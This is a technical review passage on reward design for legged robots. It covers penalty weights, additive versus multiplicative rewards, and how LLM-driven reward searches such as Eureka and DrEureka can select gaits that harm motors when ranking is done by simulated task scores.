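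A slip penalty misses a foot that slams straight down without sliding, so a separate impact penalty is needed. To soften contact and lower the risk of hardware damage, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz subtract 0.00002 times the sum of squared foot forces from the reward. For a 12-kilogram robot standing on four feet, this penalty is about 0.07. When the robot lands on one foot with three times its body weight, the penalty rises to about 2.5, half the maximum speed reward, but only while the impact lasts. If each foot lands this hard once in a 30-step stride and the peak lasts one step, the penalty averages about 7% of the maximum speed reward. If the reward function reads the force only once per 20-millisecond decision, it can also miss a peak that rises and falls within 10 milliseconds.

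Olsen and colleagues built a 14.5-kilogram quadruped that can jump a metre high. To protect it from hard landings, they penalised squared ground forces, rewarded a gradual slowdown on landing, and ended the training episode when the deceleration passed a threshold. On the real robot they still capped motor torque at 18 newton-metres, below the 24.8 that its strongest motors can produce. For the highest jump they caught the robot in the air with a rope to spare its motors and gears.

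### Posture

Posture terms penalise tilt, a body height away from the target, or joint angles away from a nominal stance, ‖q − q_nominal‖². They discourage crouching and hip-dragging gaits that no other term clearly penalises. The Go1 reward falls by 7.5% when the body is 5 centimetres too low, so training would still favour a crouch if the extra speed more than made up for the loss.

If the target height requires deeply bent knees, the posture term also rewards the static load that overheats a motor. Trembling incurs almost no penalty in any posture term, because the trembling joint strays only 0.35 degrees to either side of its average position.

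### Why the weights are fragile

The largest penalty weight in the Go1 reward, 0.6 for height, is 120 million times the smallest, 0.000000005 for joint acceleration. Most of this difference comes from the units, as in the ANYmal reward.

Training code also commonly multiplies every weight by the length of a time step, as *Shape Your Body* (2026) does. *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024) gives its action-rate weight as 0.01dt, which for a step of 0.02 seconds is the 0.0002 in the table. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists an action-rate weight of 0.01 for the Go1, next to a speed weight of 1.5. Weights from different rewards can be compared only as ratios to other weights in the same reward, and copying a single number from one reward into another can make it wrong by a factor of 50.

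The effect of the action-rate weight also depends on how the software turns the policy's output into a target angle. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz multiply the output by 0.2, while *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies it by 0.8. To move the target by the same angle, the first policy has to change its output four times as much, so a squared action-rate penalty with the same weight would be 16 times as large. The controller gain Kp is also 20 in the first study and 4 in the second, so the same change of target produces five times the torque on the first robot.

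A penalty weight that is too small has little effect, and one that is too large makes the robot stand still. Liang and colleagues tested this on a simulated Go1 by varying only the energy weight. At 0, the robot bounced at every speed, landing on all four feet almost together. At 0.5, it still used much more energy per metre than at 1.0. At 1.5, it stopped moving when the commanded speed was above 1.9 metres per second. A weight of 1.0 worked in all their tests, including on a simulated ANYmal. They attribute this to a formula that keeps the speed and energy rewards on the same 0-to-1 scale and divides energy by distance travelled. Careful scaling may widen the usable range.

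Kordos and colleagues found a narrower range of workable weights when they turned the hardware limits of a simulated Go2 into penalties. They tried weights of 0.1, 10 and 50, and only 10 produced a stable trot.

The human-written Go1 reward shows why a robot may learn to stand still. At a commanded speed of 0.375 metres per second, a motionless robot already earns 57% of the speed reward because its speed error is small. Walking can add only the other 43%, so it raises the total reward only if the penalties it adds come to less than that. At a commanded 2 metres per second, standing still earns almost nothing, but a robot early in training that manages 0.5 metres per second earns only about 0.01% of the speed reward, too little to offset the penalties for moving. This would explain why Ma and colleagues found that robots trained with this reward made little progress with a fixed target of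 2 metres per second, but learned when the commanded speed started low and rose during training.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) avoids this trade-off by rewarding the robot only for being at its destination at the end of the episode, while still applying penalties throughout. This gives the robot an incentive to delay walking, because discounting makes later penalties count for less. The paper adds a temporary reward for exploring early in training.

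### Adding penalties or multiplying them

Liang and colleagues write locomotion rewards in a general form that covers two common designs. One subtracts the penalties from the task reward, as Rudin and colleagues did for ANYmal:

r = task reward − penalties

The other multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the penalties grow, as Margolis and Agrawal did for the Go1:

r = task reward × exp(−penalties)

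If the best possible task reward is 1 and the penalties for moving total 0.25, a robot that already walks well earns 0.75 with subtraction and 0.78 with multiplication, so the choice hardly matters. Under the same penalties, a beginner whose task reward is only 0.1 earns −0.15 with subtraction and 0.08 with multiplication. A robot that stands still and scores nothing on the task earns zero under either formula, so the beginner does better to stop moving if the penalties are subtracted but to keep trying if they are multiplied.

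Subtracting penalties can also make the total reward negative at most steps, and the robot can then lose less by ending the episode early, for instance by falling. Freitag and colleagues scaled their mobile robot's penalty terms to run from −1 to 1 instead of −1 to 0, to discourage the policy from "learning to crash immediately". *Shape Your Body* raises any negative total to zero and adds a small reward for staying upright. With that floor, once the penalties have cancelled out the task reward, more violent motion brings no further penalty.

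When penalties multiply the task reward, a robot that walks badly gains almost nothing by smoothing its motion, because there is little task reward to multiply. Making an already very rough motion rougher also changes the reward little. With a perfect task reward of 1, raising the penalties from 3 to 4 lowers the total reward from 0.05 to 0.02, whereas subtracting the penalties would lower it by 1. Multiplying several factors together can also shrink the reward to almost nothing. Five factors of 0.5 leave 3% of it, and the robot gets very little information about which one to improve.

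### Gaits from an energy penalty

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, replaced the usual list of penalties with a single charge for mechanical power. Their reward for the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped, has three parts:

r = −20 × |v_x − target| − |v_y|² − |ω_yaw|² − 0.04 × Σ τᵢq̇ᵢ + 20 × target

The last term is a bonus for staying up. It exactly cancels the penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot gets zero reward. A robot that walks at the right speed gets a positive reward as long as it uses less than 500 joules per metre.

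They trained one policy for each of three speeds. The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, moving one foot at a time. It trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5. In simulation, walking used 31 joules per metre, compared with 87 for a conventional planning controller that does not minimise energy. Trotting used 41 compared with 77, and bouncing used 91 compared with 94. The real A1 used the same footfall sequences, though it averaged 1.71 metres per second instead of 1.5 in the fastest gait.

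Every policy trained without the energy term made the robot tap its feet at high frequency. Fu and colleagues say this motion can burn the joint motors and does not transfer to hardware. With the energy term, the quantities that other researchers penalise, including torque, foot slip and joint speed, fell during training although the reward had no terms for them.

But the energy penalty was not enough by itself. All ten policies that the group trained on flat ground developed tilted, unstable gaits, and good gaits appeared only on slightly uneven terrain. The software also limited each joint's target angle to within 0.15 radians of the standing pose at the hips and 0.4 radians at the other joints. Fu and colleagues suggest also penalizing ground impacts on rough terrain, which "can otherwise damage the hardware quickly".

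Later work confirms that energy penalties help, but shows that they miss a lot. Kordos and colleagues trained Go2 policies with a power penalty but no limits on torque, joint speed, acceleration, action rate or tilt. The policies exploited errors in the simulator and, on average, exceeded the limit they broke most often in 53.4% of control steps. On flat ground they also used more than five times as much energy per metre as policies trained with both the power penalty and the limits. Fu and colleagues may have avoided this because their narrow range of target angles kept their policies from commanding extreme positions.

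With the limits in place, the energy penalty improved the real Go2's performance on a course with a 10-centimetre platform, a 20-centimetre platform and a downward ramp. The robot succeeded in four of five attempts with the penalty and in none of five without it. It exceeded a limit in about 1% of steps with the penalty and 14% without. The policy without the penalty spent roughly a quarter of its time with all four feet off the ground, which made it sensitive to small timing errors.

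The link between speed and gait is less settled. Liang and colleagues trained a single Go1 policy that walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones, including on the real robot. Kordos and colleagues trained policies that trotted at every speed, perhaps because they did not divide the power penalty by distance travelled.

### Learning the task first

If penalties tempt a beginner to stand still, one remedy is to add them after the robot has learned the task. Kordos and colleagues, for example, raise the energy weight gradually over the first 12,000 training iterations. Freitag and colleagues tested the idea more systematically. They split the reward into a task part and a behaviour part:

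r = (1 − w) × task + w × behaviour

Training starts with the weight w at zero. When the task reward stops improving, the software automatically raises w to its final value over 200,000 steps. It starts raising w when a line fitted to recent results is nearly flat and the policy has improved on random behaviour by at least half. The software stores the two parts of the reward separately so it can re-score old experience with the new weight instead of discarding it.

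Two-stage training was tested on four simulated manipulation tasks with penalties on action changes, changes in joint speed and action size. With a final weight of 0.25, it succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training. On a simulated mobile robot, it raised success from 52.4% to 65.8%. The exact timing of the switch mattered little, unless it came before the robot had learned the task.

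The penalty's weight still matters. At a weight of 0.75, both methods succeeded close to 0% of the time on the manipulation tasks, so too heavy a penalty can make a robot unlearn what it already knows. A higher success rate also doesn't mean gentler motion. With one of the two learning algorithms, the mobile robot took smaller actions under ordinary training than under the two-stage method. All the results come from simulation with three random seeds, so they don't show whether either version would be easier on real motors.

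The method also needs an algorithm that can reuse old experience, which rules out PPO, the usual choice for walking robots. Raising the weights gradually does work with PPO, as the Go2 policies show. Freitag and colleagues cite one study on autonomous trucks that found reward curricula largely ineffective.

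## How the search for a reward selects the harmful gait

An engineer who tunes a walking reward by hand watches the robot between attempts and raises a weight when a leg drags. An automated search instead trains a policy on every reward the language model writes, scores each policy in the simulator, and bases the next round of rewards on the one whose policy scored highest. Whether a penalty term stays in the reward depends on how it affects that score.

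### The Eureka loop

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as a loop, and most later systems copy its outline.

1. **Prompt.** GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward removed. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as joint angles or fingertip positions. The prompt asks for a reward that will help the robot learn the task and doesn't mention hardware.
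2. **Sampling.** GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. **Training.** PPO trains a policy on each reward that runs. The training settings stay the same throughout and come from the original benchmarks, whose designers had tuned them to suit the human-written rewards.
4. **Ranking.** The software computes the task score of each trained policy and picks the highest.
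5. **Feedback.** The winning reward goes back into the prompt with a record of its training, which gives the task score and the value of each reward term at regular intervals. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations on it.

After five rounds, the search returns the reward with the highest score from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, so each task used up to 400 reward functions.

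The feedback strongly affects the score. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single round of 32. When they removed the record of each term from the feedback and left only the task score, the average result on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues published one such exchange from DrEureka's yoga-ball task. GPT-4's first reward had terms for height, balance and smooth actions, with a weight of 0.1 on smoothness. Given the training record, GPT-4 raised that weight to 0.5 and rewrote the height term. The average task score during training rose from 115 to 407.

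The training record also shows how rough the commands were. Dividing the smoothness penalty at the last checkpoint by its weight and by the episode length gives the average change in the policy's raw output, per joint and per step. This was about 3.0 under the first reward and 1.8 under the second. This round of feedback made the robot better at the task and smoother, although 1.8 is still three-quarters of the change in the earlier trembling-knee example. Some of the measured change comes from the random exploration that PPO adds during training.

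The prompt for this task included an instruction to penalise jittery actions, so GPT-4 had a reason to raise the weight. But the task score on the yoga ball is the number of time steps before the robot falls, so a policy that trembled the whole time would score as well as a calm one that stayed up equally long.

### What the task score leaves out

None of the 29 task scores in the Eureka paper includes torque, power, joint speed or contact force either. The score is the distance covered for the simulated humanoid, the negative of the error in speed and turning rate for ANYmal, and success alone for the two-handed tasks.

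A penalty term can still raise such a score indirectly. If a robot falls because it thrashes, a penalty on thrashing keeps it upright for longer, so the search keeps the penalty. The search may drop penalties that protect only the hardware, such as a torque penalty on a gait that is already stable in simulation, because they slow the robot somewhat without improving anything the score measures. Since violent motion often scores higher in simulation, Ma and colleagues conclude that a search like Eureka comes to favour rewards without safety terms.

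Testing more candidates makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one reward in twenty leads to a gait that harms the motors, and that such a gait always outscores a clean one. An engineer who tries six rewards by hand has about a 26% chance of getting a harmful gait, and will probably notice it on the screen. A round of 16 candidates has a 56% chance of containing at least one, and 80 independent candidates have a 98% chance. Ranking by score selects a harmful gait whenever one is present, and the next round consists of variations on the reward that produced it.

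The feedback prompt may add to the problem because it lists discarding a reward term as one option if the term barely changes during training. That makes sense for a term meant to teach the robot something. But a collision penalty also barely changes when the robot never collides, and removing it lets collisions return. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, though in the yoga-ball exchange GPT-4 kept and strengthened its smoothness penalty.

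Computing the score on the real robot would avoid this problem, but a five-round search would then require hardware tests of 80 policies, many of them untried gaits from a first draft of the reward. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, treats this testing burden as central. It argues that the programs are becoming easy to write, while trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard to get. One of its examples is Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes training environments. A full run costs about 15 dollars in model fees and takes about 24 hours on eight graphics cards, before any testing on a robot.

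### The Go1 search without a safety instruction

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in DrEureka. Ma and colleagues ran the reward search for the Go1 twice. One prompt specified only a forward speed of exactly 2 metres per second. The other added a safety instruction for steady, smooth motion at a given body height with an upright posture. Both searches used the same task score. To isolate the effect of the reward, the team trained both final policies without domain randomisation and ran them on the real robot.

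| | With safety instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in simulation (m/s) | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.83 ± 0.05 |
| Speed on the real Go1 (m/s) | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Distance on the 5-metre track (m) | 4.17 ± 1.04 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Task score per step, from simulated speed | about 0.70 | about 0.89 |
| Task score per step, from real speed | about 0.08 | about 0 |

The policy in the right-hand column is the gait described earlier, which dragged three feet and a hip and fell at the start line.

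The two rows of task scores are not in the paper. They come from putting the mean speeds into the published formula, which the software adds up over all the steps of an episode:

score per step = exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

For 1.83 metres per second this gives exp(−0.116), or 0.89, and for 1.70 it gives exp(−0.36), or 0.70. If both rewards had been in the same round, the search would have kept the one whose gait fails and discarded the one whose gait works. With the real speeds, the same formula would have scored the working gait higher, so the error in this case came from scoring the gaits in simulation.

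Mean speeds only approximate the real score, which averages the formula over every step, so a robot that alternates between too fast and too slow scores lower than its mean speed suggests. This could reverse the ranking only if the dragging gait was much less steady than the safer one. If the safer gait held a constant 1.70 metres per second, the dragging gait's speed would need a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres per second for the two scores to be equal. Speeds also vary between training runs. At one standard deviation above its mean, the safer policy runs at 1.81, which beats the dragging policy's 1.78 at one standard deviation below its mean. A search that trains one policy per reward could therefore pick the safer one by luck.

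### A reward that already had a smoothness term

It would be easy to assume that the failing reward contained nothing but speed. In fact GPT-4 had included two penalties without being asked:

r = exp(−(v_x − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 × |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| − 0.25 × ‖ω‖

The first term rewards matching the target speed, the second penalises changes in the policy's output, and the third penalises rotation of the body about any axis. (The text of the appendix points to the wrong table for this reward, the one that holds the human-written terms.)

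The smoothness penalty was not negligible. If |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| means the average change per joint, as it does in the yoga-ball reward, then the penalty for a change of norm 1 spread evenly over the twelve joints is 7% of the maximum speed reward. Under the human-written Go1 reward from the previous section, the penalty for the same change is 1%. The machine-written penalty is stronger for changes with a norm below about 7.

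The human-written reward has terms for body height, tilt, collisions and joint limits, but this one has no terms for posture or contact. A robot can drag its hip across the floor with smooth commands and a steady body, so neither penalty lowers its reward much. Ma and colleagues also conclude that a generic smoothing term does not by itself rule out awkward behaviour.

The rotation penalty may have encouraged the dragging, because a body that slides along on its hip can't pitch or roll much. The reward's speed term rises much more slowly with speed than the task score does. Going from 1.70 to 1.83 metres per second adds only 0.03 to the reward, the same as slowing the body's rotation by 0.12 radians per second. Ma and colleagues don't report rotation speeds for either gait, so this explanation is a guess, though it is consistent with these numbers.

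The experiment is limited evidence because it compares only two searches on one task. The two prompts differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show whether the request for smoothness or the request for a given body height made the difference. The failing reward already had a smoothness term, though, which points to height and posture. The paper gives the final reward of each search but no scores for the losing candidates, so GPT-4 may have written few safety terms because nobody asked for them, or it may have written some that lost in the ranking. Ma and colleagues' account and the calculation above support the second explanation, but confirming it would require seeing the losing candidates.

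Ma and colleagues also considered adding safety terms by hand after the search, but decided against it because someone would have to write them, and a term that is too large can make the robot overly cautious. They didn't test this option, but Freitag and colleagues' two-stage training suggests that penalties added late can work if their weight is modest.

### High scores on simulated humanoids

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a larger comparison from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 published search methods, including Eureka, in one framework. The paper compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks with a nearly equal training budget. Each search trains 40 policies, from five rounds of eight rewards, except with CARD, which trains only four. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

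In two of the tasks, both from HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Most of the methods ranked their policies on these tasks by the reference reward that people had written for the benchmark. This reward multiplies terms for posture, progress towards 1 metre per second and low control effort, so it penalises effort, unlike the scores in the Eureka paper.

Two members of the team then watched videos of the trained policies and rated each on two five-point scales, one for completing the task and one for moving as they expected. Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the paper describes them as flailing frenetically. The penalty for control effort evidently did not prevent this.

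The team also checked whether the training algorithm was causing these motions. They scripted two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the learned policies. So the reference reward itself rewards motions that no one would call walking or crawling, and a search that ranks by it does not select against them.

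The nine policies show that a high score doesn't guarantee a natural gait, but they don't show that ranking by score made the gaits worse. The raters gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings on these two tasks, so the low-scoring policies looked bad too. Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the purpose of the study, though the videos hid which method had produced each policy.

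The problem also varies a lot between tasks. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated arm, the raters' naturalness ratings tracked the benchmark score fairly closely (rank correlation 0.71). An arm has fewer strange ways to open a drawer than a humanoid has to move forward. Over the whole study, the raters judged that 75 clips completed the task, and only 11 of those looked clearly unnatural.

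In the same study, a simulated assistive arm that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Simulated contacts can produce unrealistic spikes, so a real arm might never reach that figure. But the ranking did not rule out a motion that would badly hurt a person and put an equally heavy load on the arm's own gears.

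None of these policies ran on a real robot, and the team did not report motor torques. The flailing may well harm hardware, but the only evidence for this is how it looks.

### Whether more rounds repair the reward

Some results suggest that a search can correct its own bad rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat reward writing as debugging. They trained agents on small grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. One machine-written reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to collect it by walking in circles, reaching the goal about 5% of the time.

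If the reward is high but the success rate is below 20%, their software warns the language model that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task, and the model revises the code. On one key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with no added reward, 58.3% with a reward written in one attempt and 97.6% with a reward revised up to three times. On another, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%.

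Much of this gain seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues removed the specific warnings from the prompt but kept a fixed list of typical failures, the two tasks still reached 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test of three language models on two tasks, they put the same advice in the one-attempt prompt as in the revision prompt. None of the six differences in results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

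On simulated running and hopping robots, revision made almost no difference. The average return went from 2,190 with one attempt to 2,215 with revision for the runner, and from 485 to 472 for the hopper. These tasks have no clear moment of success, so the team had to replace the success check with a check of whether the return was still improving.

The check that worked in the grid worlds depends on a gap between the reward and the task score, and the Go1's dragging gait had no such gap. In simulation, the robot ran close to the target speed, so both its reward for speed and its task score were high. A further round would have presented the gait to the language model as a success.

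*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows the same pattern in manipulation, with feedback helping most where the score is still low. Given a fixed budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did equally well on seven of ten Meta-World tasks whether it wrote them all at once or over several rounds, though on one of the seven, pushing an object, variation between seeds made the trend hard to read. On the three harder tasks, a single round did worst and more rounds helped.

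The rounds also don't lead back to the human-written reward. The team measured the distance between each round's best reward and this reference, where zero means that the two rewards favour the same behaviour. Over five rounds of four methods on the ten Meta-World tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 cases and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the reference didn't score better either. If the human-written reward contains a term that protects the robot, the search will not tend to rediscover it.

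Rounds of feedback change the gait when the feedback describes the gait. In the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues kept the same feedback loop but replaced the automatic record of training with comments typed by a person watching a simulated humanoid run. The resulting policy ran a bit slower, with a more stable gait. A large majority of 20 people new to the project preferred it to the policy with the best score, though this was a small test judged from video.

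*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quadruped that is told to trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag, and earns a high reward for moving forward. Its search replaces the human observer with a model that watches video of each trained policy and describes it in words. The search also stores every past reward function in a tree, so the language model can return to an earlier version when a change makes the gait worse. At the end, the search picks the policy whose description best matches the request.

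ROOT beat Eureka on three gaits of a simulated Go2 when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the rewards for both methods. On a measure that combines survival, speed, footfall pattern and smoothness, ROOT scored 86.8% to Eureka's 79.6% for trotting, and 78.4% to 74.9% for pacing. The canter was scored by the share of strides with the right footfall pattern, weighted by survival, and ROOT reached 70.5% to Eureka's 0.8%. Text2Reward reached 67.8% on the same task, so Eureka's failure there does not show that a search needs video. People comparing pairs of clips preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of cases, depending on the comparison, and 51% is close to chance.

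A description of a video can reveal a dragging leg, which the Go1's task score could not. It can't reveal torque or heat, so it would probably have missed the problem with the loaded Go2, which overheated in a smooth crouch.

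## The safety instruction in DrEureka and the rewards it produced

A search that ranks rewards by simulated speed keeps a harmful gait whenever that gait is the fastest. In DrEureka, Ma and colleagues kept this ranking but added a safety instruction to the prompt GPT-4 receives before it writes a reward. In a few sentences, they asked for steady, smooth motion suited to a real robot.

### Where the instruction enters the search

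The instruction becomes part of the task description, which GPT-4 receives along with the simulator's source code. Ma and colleagues write the search as

R, π = Eureka(M, l_task + l_safety)

where R is the best reward, π is the policy trained on it, M is the simulated environment, and the two l's are the pieces of text. The rest of the loop is the same as in Eureka, and the task score for walking still depends only on forward speed.

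The instruction therefore changes which rewards enter the ranking, but the ranking still does not account for motor damage. In the earlier illustration, where one reward in twenty was harmful, a search of 80 candidates was almost certain to include at least one harmful reward. If an instruction cut that share to one in two hundred, the chance would still be 33%.

Ma and colleagues preferred the safety instruction to adding penalties to the finished reward by hand. They thought hand-added penalties would take extra work, could make the robot overcautious, and would not account for interactions with the existing terms. They expected GPT-4 to balance the terms better if it wrote them all together.

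Someone who knows the robot still has to write the instruction, because it must give the right torso height and list what to avoid. But a sentence is easier to write than a weighted reward term, and GPT-4 can adjust the weight from one round to the next.

The worry about dominant penalties is well founded. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Claude run more than 70 training experiments on a simulated twelve-joint quadruped. Claude tuned weights and copied terms from public code rather than writing rewards from scratch. In the first runs, penalties on posture and rough control cancelled out the reward for following the commanded speed almost immediately. Claude later added four terms for gait and symmetry, some with heavy weights, and in the worst runs every episode ended with the robot's body touching the ground. Moderate weights then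 gave the best results up to that point.

Claude could correct the heavy weights because they ruined the results, but a penalty that is too weak does not show up this way. In the last round of experiments, Claude doubled the torque penalty, and no run beat the earlier best. Khandelwal and Gupta judged runs mainly by speed error and by how often the robot lasted the whole episode, so a drop in torque would not have counted as progress. A search guided by a task score is therefore likely to correct a penalty that dominates the reward but not one that is missing. This is probably a better argument for the safety instruction than the danger of overcautious robots.

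### The walking prompt and its five factors

For the walking task, Ma and colleagues asked for a reward that makes the Go1 run at exactly 2 metres per second. In their safety instruction, they wrote that the policy will run on a real robot and should be as steady and stable as possible, with a minimal action rate. They also asked for the torso to stay level and near a height of 0.34 metres, and for the legs to move smoothly and avoid the joint limits.

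GPT-4's final reward has five factors, one for each of these requests. It multiplies them, and each factor is at most 1.

| Request | Factor | Example | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at 2 m/s | exp(−\|v_x − 2\|) | 1.7 m/s | 26% |
| Torso near 0.34 m | exp(−5 × \|height − 0.34\|) | 5 cm too low | 22% |
| Torso level | exp(−5 × ‖g − g_level‖) | 10 degrees of tilt | 58% |
| Avoid joint limits | 0 if any joint is past its limit, otherwise 1 | any violation | 100% |
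| Smooth legs, minimal action rate | exp(−0.1 × ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖) | change of norm 1; of norm 5 | 10%; 39% |

Here g is the direction of gravity measured from the body, and g_level is its value when the body is level.

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. As long as every joint is within its limits, the reward is therefore

r = exp(−|v_x − 2| − 5 × |height − 0.34| − 5 × ‖g − g_level‖ − 0.1 × ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖)

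This weights the errors against each other in fixed proportions. A speed error of 0.1 metres per second lowers the reward as much as a height error of 2 centimetres, a tilt of 1.1 degrees or an action change of norm 1. The trembling knee from the earlier example, whose raw output changes by 2.4 at every step, lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 0.24 metres per second. Under the human-written reward, the same tremble was equivalent to a speed error of 0.13 metres per second.

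GPT-4's reward function penalizes bad posture more heavily than the human-written one. A torso 5 centimetres too low reduces the speed reward by 22%, compared with 7.5% under the human-written function, and a tilt of 10 degrees reduces it by 58%, compared with 15%. Under GPT-4's function, a robot that drags its hip at 1.83 metres per second, with its torso 15 centimetres too low and tilted by 10 degrees, gets a reward of at most 0.17. A robot that stands still in the right posture gets 0.14, and one that walks upright at only 0.5 metres per second gets 0.22. Training would therefore be unlikely to settle on dragging the hip.

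The speed factor also makes learning easier. With the human-written reward and a fixed target of 2 metres per second, a policy that still moves slowly earns almost nothing. Under GPT-4's reward, speeding up from 0 to 0.5 metres per second raises the total by 65%. This probably explains why Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4's reward worked without a gradually rising target speed.

On the real Go1, the two rewards did about equally well when the team trained policies on both with the same human-designed physics settings. Policies trained on GPT-4's reward averaged 1.35 metres per second and covered 4.83 of the track's 5 metres. Those trained on the human-written reward averaged 1.32 metres per second and covered 4.17 metres, with much more variation between trials. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4's reward because its policies were trained only for 2 metres per second, while those using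 the human-written reward were trained for a range of speeds.

GPT-4 added no safety terms beyond what the instruction covered. The reward has no term for collisions, foot slip, landing force, joint acceleration or torque. A robot that slammed its feet down would still receive the full reward if its torso stayed level and its commands changed slowly.

### The yoga-ball prompt and its revisions

The yoga-ball prompt has fewer numbers about posture and more advice about the motors. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 to keep the robot's body at least as high as the top of the ball and to put safety, robustness and feasibility ahead of performance. They asked for penalties on unsafe or infeasible actions and on jittery or fast ones that might burn out the motors. They told GPT-4 to keep these penalties' weights small and suggested a weight near 0.00001 for any term that used torque.

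DrEureka supplied the torque number because GPT-4 could not have worked it out from the source code. The simulator predicts torques with a small neural network trained on logs from real motors, so the code contains no formula that shows how large the values are.

In the revision described earlier, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth actions from 0.1 to 0.5. The weight is 1.0 in the final reward, despite the request to keep penalties small.

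The weight mattered because the commands became rougher as the robot's balance improved. In the log, the policy's raw output changed by about 1.1 per joint and step at the first checkpoint of both training runs. PPO's random exploration produces that much change by itself if its standard deviation is 1, a common starting value. The change then rose to 3.0 with the lower weight and 1.8 with the higher one.

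At the last checkpoint, the robot stayed on the simulated ball for about 18 seconds with the smoothness penalty's weight at 0.5, compared with 5 seconds at 0.1. GPT-4 also doubled the weight of the height term in the same revision, so the log isn't enough to tell how much of the gain came from smoother actions. The smoothness penalty offset 18% of the positive reward at the lower weight and 32% at the higher one. The robot still learned at the higher weight, though that penalty is heavy by the usual standards.

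The final reward is a sum of four terms, because the simulator's code expects a separate function for each term and adds up the results:

- **Height:** 1.5 × exp((height − ball diameter) / 7), or zero if the body is below the top of the ball.
- **Balance:** 2 × exp(−distance / 5), averaged over the four feet, where the distance runs from each foot to the top of the ball.
- **Smooth actions:** −1.0 × the average change in raw output per joint.
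- **Large actions:** −0.3 × the average size of the raw output per joint.

The distances are in metres, so the divisors of 7 and 5 keep the height and balance terms almost constant. Moving a foot from the top of the ball to a point 1 metre away lowers its balance term only from 2 to 1.64. In effect, the robot receives a reward of about 3.5 for every step it stays up, minus the two penalties for rough or large commands.

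On a real 34-inch ball in the lab, the robot stayed balanced for an average of 15.4 seconds. A person held its leash parallel to the ground so that the leash gave no upward support. The time in simulation was shorter, at 10.7 seconds, because Ma and colleagues varied the physics widely there and pushed the robot. Outdoors, with a limit on the robot's speed, the policy ran for more than four minutes over grass and wooden bridges. The robot also stayed balanced when the team kicked the ball or let some air out of it.

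These runs show that the reward transfers on a task for which no human-written reward existed. They are much weaker evidence that the motors were safe, because the runs were short and Ma and colleagues report no motor temperatures for the ball task.

### What a rough command costs

The table gives the penalty for one step's change in the policy's command as a share of the reward for doing the task perfectly, so that penalties can be compared across reward functions. For the yoga ball, the reward for doing the task perfectly is about 3.5.

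| Reward | Change of norm 1 | Change of norm 5 | One trembling knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, walking | 1% | 25% | 6% |
| DrEureka, walking | 10% | 39% | 21% |
| Failing reward, as printed | 25% | 125% | 60% |
| Failing reward, if the code averages over joints | 7% | 36% | 5% |
| DrEureka, yoga ball | 8% | 41% | 6% |

GPT-4 wrote the failing reward without a safety instruction, and that reward led to the gait that dragged a hip. Read literally, the bars in the printed formula denote a norm, so the smoothness term subtracts 0.25 for a change of norm 1 and 1.25 for a change of norm 5, while perfect speed adds only 1. But the code may average over the twelve joints, as it does for the yoga ball, so the table gives both readings. The rows that average over joints assume that norms of 1 and 5 are spread evenly across them. Averaging penalizes a single trembling joint too little because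 it dilutes that joint's change.

On the literal reading, the failing reward penalized rough commands about three times as heavily as the successful walking reward. On the averaged reading, the two penalties are nearly the same, except when a single joint trembles. Either way, a weak smoothness penalty is unlikely to explain the failure. The successful reward also has factors for height, tilt and joint limits, which the failing one lacks, so these probably made the difference.

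This is an inference from the printed formulas. The rewards also differ in how they combine their terms and in the shape of their speed terms, and GPT-4 wrote each in a separate search. Removing the posture factors one at a time and retraining would test this inference, but Ma and colleagues did not run that experiment.

The speeds in simulation fit the inference. With nothing else changed, going from 1.70 to 1.83 metres per second raises the successful reward by 14%, but the failing reward by only 3% of its maximum. The successful reward therefore gave a stronger incentive for speed at this point, yet its policy ran slower. Something in the reward must have offset the gain from running faster. A change of only about 1.5 degrees in tilt or 2.6 centimetres in height would cancel a 14% gain, so a slight loss of posture at higher speed would be enough to explain the slower policy.

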